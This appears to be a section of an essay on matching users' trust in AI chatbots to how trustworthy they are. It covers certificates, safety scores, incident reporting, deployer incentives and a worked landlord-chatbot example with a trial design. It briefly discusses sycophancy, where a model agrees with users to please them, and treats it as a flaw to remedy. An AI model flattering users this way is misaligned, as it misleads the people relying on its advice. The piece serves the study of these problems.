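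These studies measure whether a label raises trust, not whether people end up trusting the right systems. A certificate deserves more trust when it is harder for unsafe systems to get. Suppose Marta thinks there is a 50% chance that a chatbot is safe. If 90% of safe chatbots and 60% of unsafe ones could earn the certificate, seeing it should raise her confidence only to 60%. If just 10% of unsafe ones could earn it, her confidence should rise to 90%. The two certificates might look identical on the screen. An interviewee in *Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025), a study of AI labels, wanted a central authority so that "not everyone is allowed to make up their own label".

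The evidence is better for scores than for certificates, at least when the scores measure accuracy, because they improved people's choices in Erlei and colleagues' simulated market. A safety score would be harder to use well. If Marta saw a single high score, she might assume it covered her son's chemistry, poisoners and her mailbox, even if the testers had examined only one of these. Separate scores would make that mistake less likely. Each score would also need a date and a version number, since an update can change how a model behaves.

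Incident reports can mislead users who compare companies. Suppose one company looks hard for misbehaviour and publishes 12 incidents a year, while a rival never looks and publishes none. A user who compared the two totals would choose the rival. Requiring every company to investigate and report would make the totals easier to compare, but someone would also have to check how thoroughly each company had looked.

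### Who pays for honest signals?

Deployers would lose customers by adopting many of these remedies. The warnings about sycophancy made people less likely to return, and first-person doubt made them less willing to use the search engine. Cheng and colleagues found that agreement has the opposite effect. Elangovan and colleagues argue that users need tools from independent parties because developers have an incentive to maximise use and revenue.

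The usual argument is that too much trust leads to failures that harm a deployer more than losing a few customers would. Interviews by Warren and colleagues give this some support. One participant said of a wrong answer with a high confidence rating, "I'll be very mad. And I would probably not use AI again." Another was more forgiving of a wrong answer that had come with a low rating. If many users feel this way, a deployer that admits doubt may keep them for longer. But these participants were reacting to imagined mistakes, and users don't discover most real ones.

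The reply also assumes that the deployer suffers the consequences when the system fails. However, Kim and colleagues mention a lawyer who put court opinions invented by ChatGPT into a legal brief in 2023, and that failure embarrassed the lawyer more than the deployer.

In an invented example, a company has 100,000 subscribers who each pay €10 a month, and honest signals would drive away 2% of them, at a cost of €240,000 a year. The signals would also cut the yearly chance of a failure that does €10 million of damage from 10% to 5%, preventing €500,000 of expected damage a year. If the company had to pay for all the damage, the signals would save it more than they cost. If customers and tenants bore 70% of it, the company would save only €150,000, less than the signals cost. Liability rules could correct this by making the company pay for more of the damage. A legal duty that also applied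 to competitors could help too, because fewer subscribers would leave if they had fewer alternatives.

The certificate in the experiments by de Almeida and colleagues made people more willing to use a system, so a company with good test results has a commercial reason to publish them. It is harder to get companies to publish results that aren't good.

### Choosing remedies for one product

Suppose a company sells landlords a chatbot that drafts letters, interprets leases and, with their permission, answers their mail overnight. Marta is a customer. The company knows from complaints and its own tests that customers like her hold five mistaken beliefs, and it has to decide what to do about each.

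| Mistaken belief | Remedy | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The deadlines are right because the letters read well | Ordinary software calculates each deadline, and the landlord sees the clause beside the date before sending | Conjecture. Prompts to check have raised intentions more clearly than checking |
| All its readings of a lease are equally reliable | First-person doubt on readings where the model's confidence is low | Tested for the wording. Matching it to confidence has been tried only by re-analysing old data |
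| It agrees with me, so I'm right about the deposit | Train the model to put the tenant's case before it gives a view | Conjecture. Experiments give good reason not to rely on a banner |
| It refused a question about a nerve agent, so it is hard to misuse | Publish outside test results on misuse, separate from accuracy | Conjecture for safety. Accuracy scores have helped people choose between systems |
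| It writes good letters, so it can handle my mail alone | The agent drafts replies but can't send legal notices, and lists everything it did each morning | Conjecture about beliefs, though the limit works even if beliefs don't change |

The company should begin with remedies that work even if Marta never reads an explanation. If software calculates the deadline, her belief that the chatbot is good with dates will do less harm. Her mistaken beliefs will also do less harm if the agent has no means of sending an eviction notice. These changes make the system itself more trustworthy, which brings it closer to what she already believes it is.

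The company should use the extra check sparingly. If 10 of Marta's 300 conversations over eight months produce a legal deadline and each check takes two minutes, the checks take her 20 minutes in total. Checks in every conversation would take ten hours, and she would soon learn to click through them. When the chatbot leaves something out for safety reasons, it should say so. The company would keep whatever notice the law requires, but would not expect it to do more than meet that requirement.

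Before offering the new version to everyone, the company could run a trial. It would randomly assign customers to the old or the new version and give each a practice letter, so that no real tenant is at risk. Some letters would have a wrong deadline and others a correct one. If half of customers miss a wrong deadline with the old version, the company would need to give letters with a wrong deadline to about 390 customers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%. It would also record how often customers change a correct deadline, how long they take and how many cancel their subscriptions over the following months. In a separate questionnaire, it would ask customers how safe they think the product is in everyday use, against misuse and when it works alone.

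If landlords with the new version catch more of the wrong deadlines but also change more of the right ones, the company will have made them warier without making them better at telling right deadlines from wrong ones, a result much like that of the lesson in Estonia. The company should then work on where the doubts appear before adding more.
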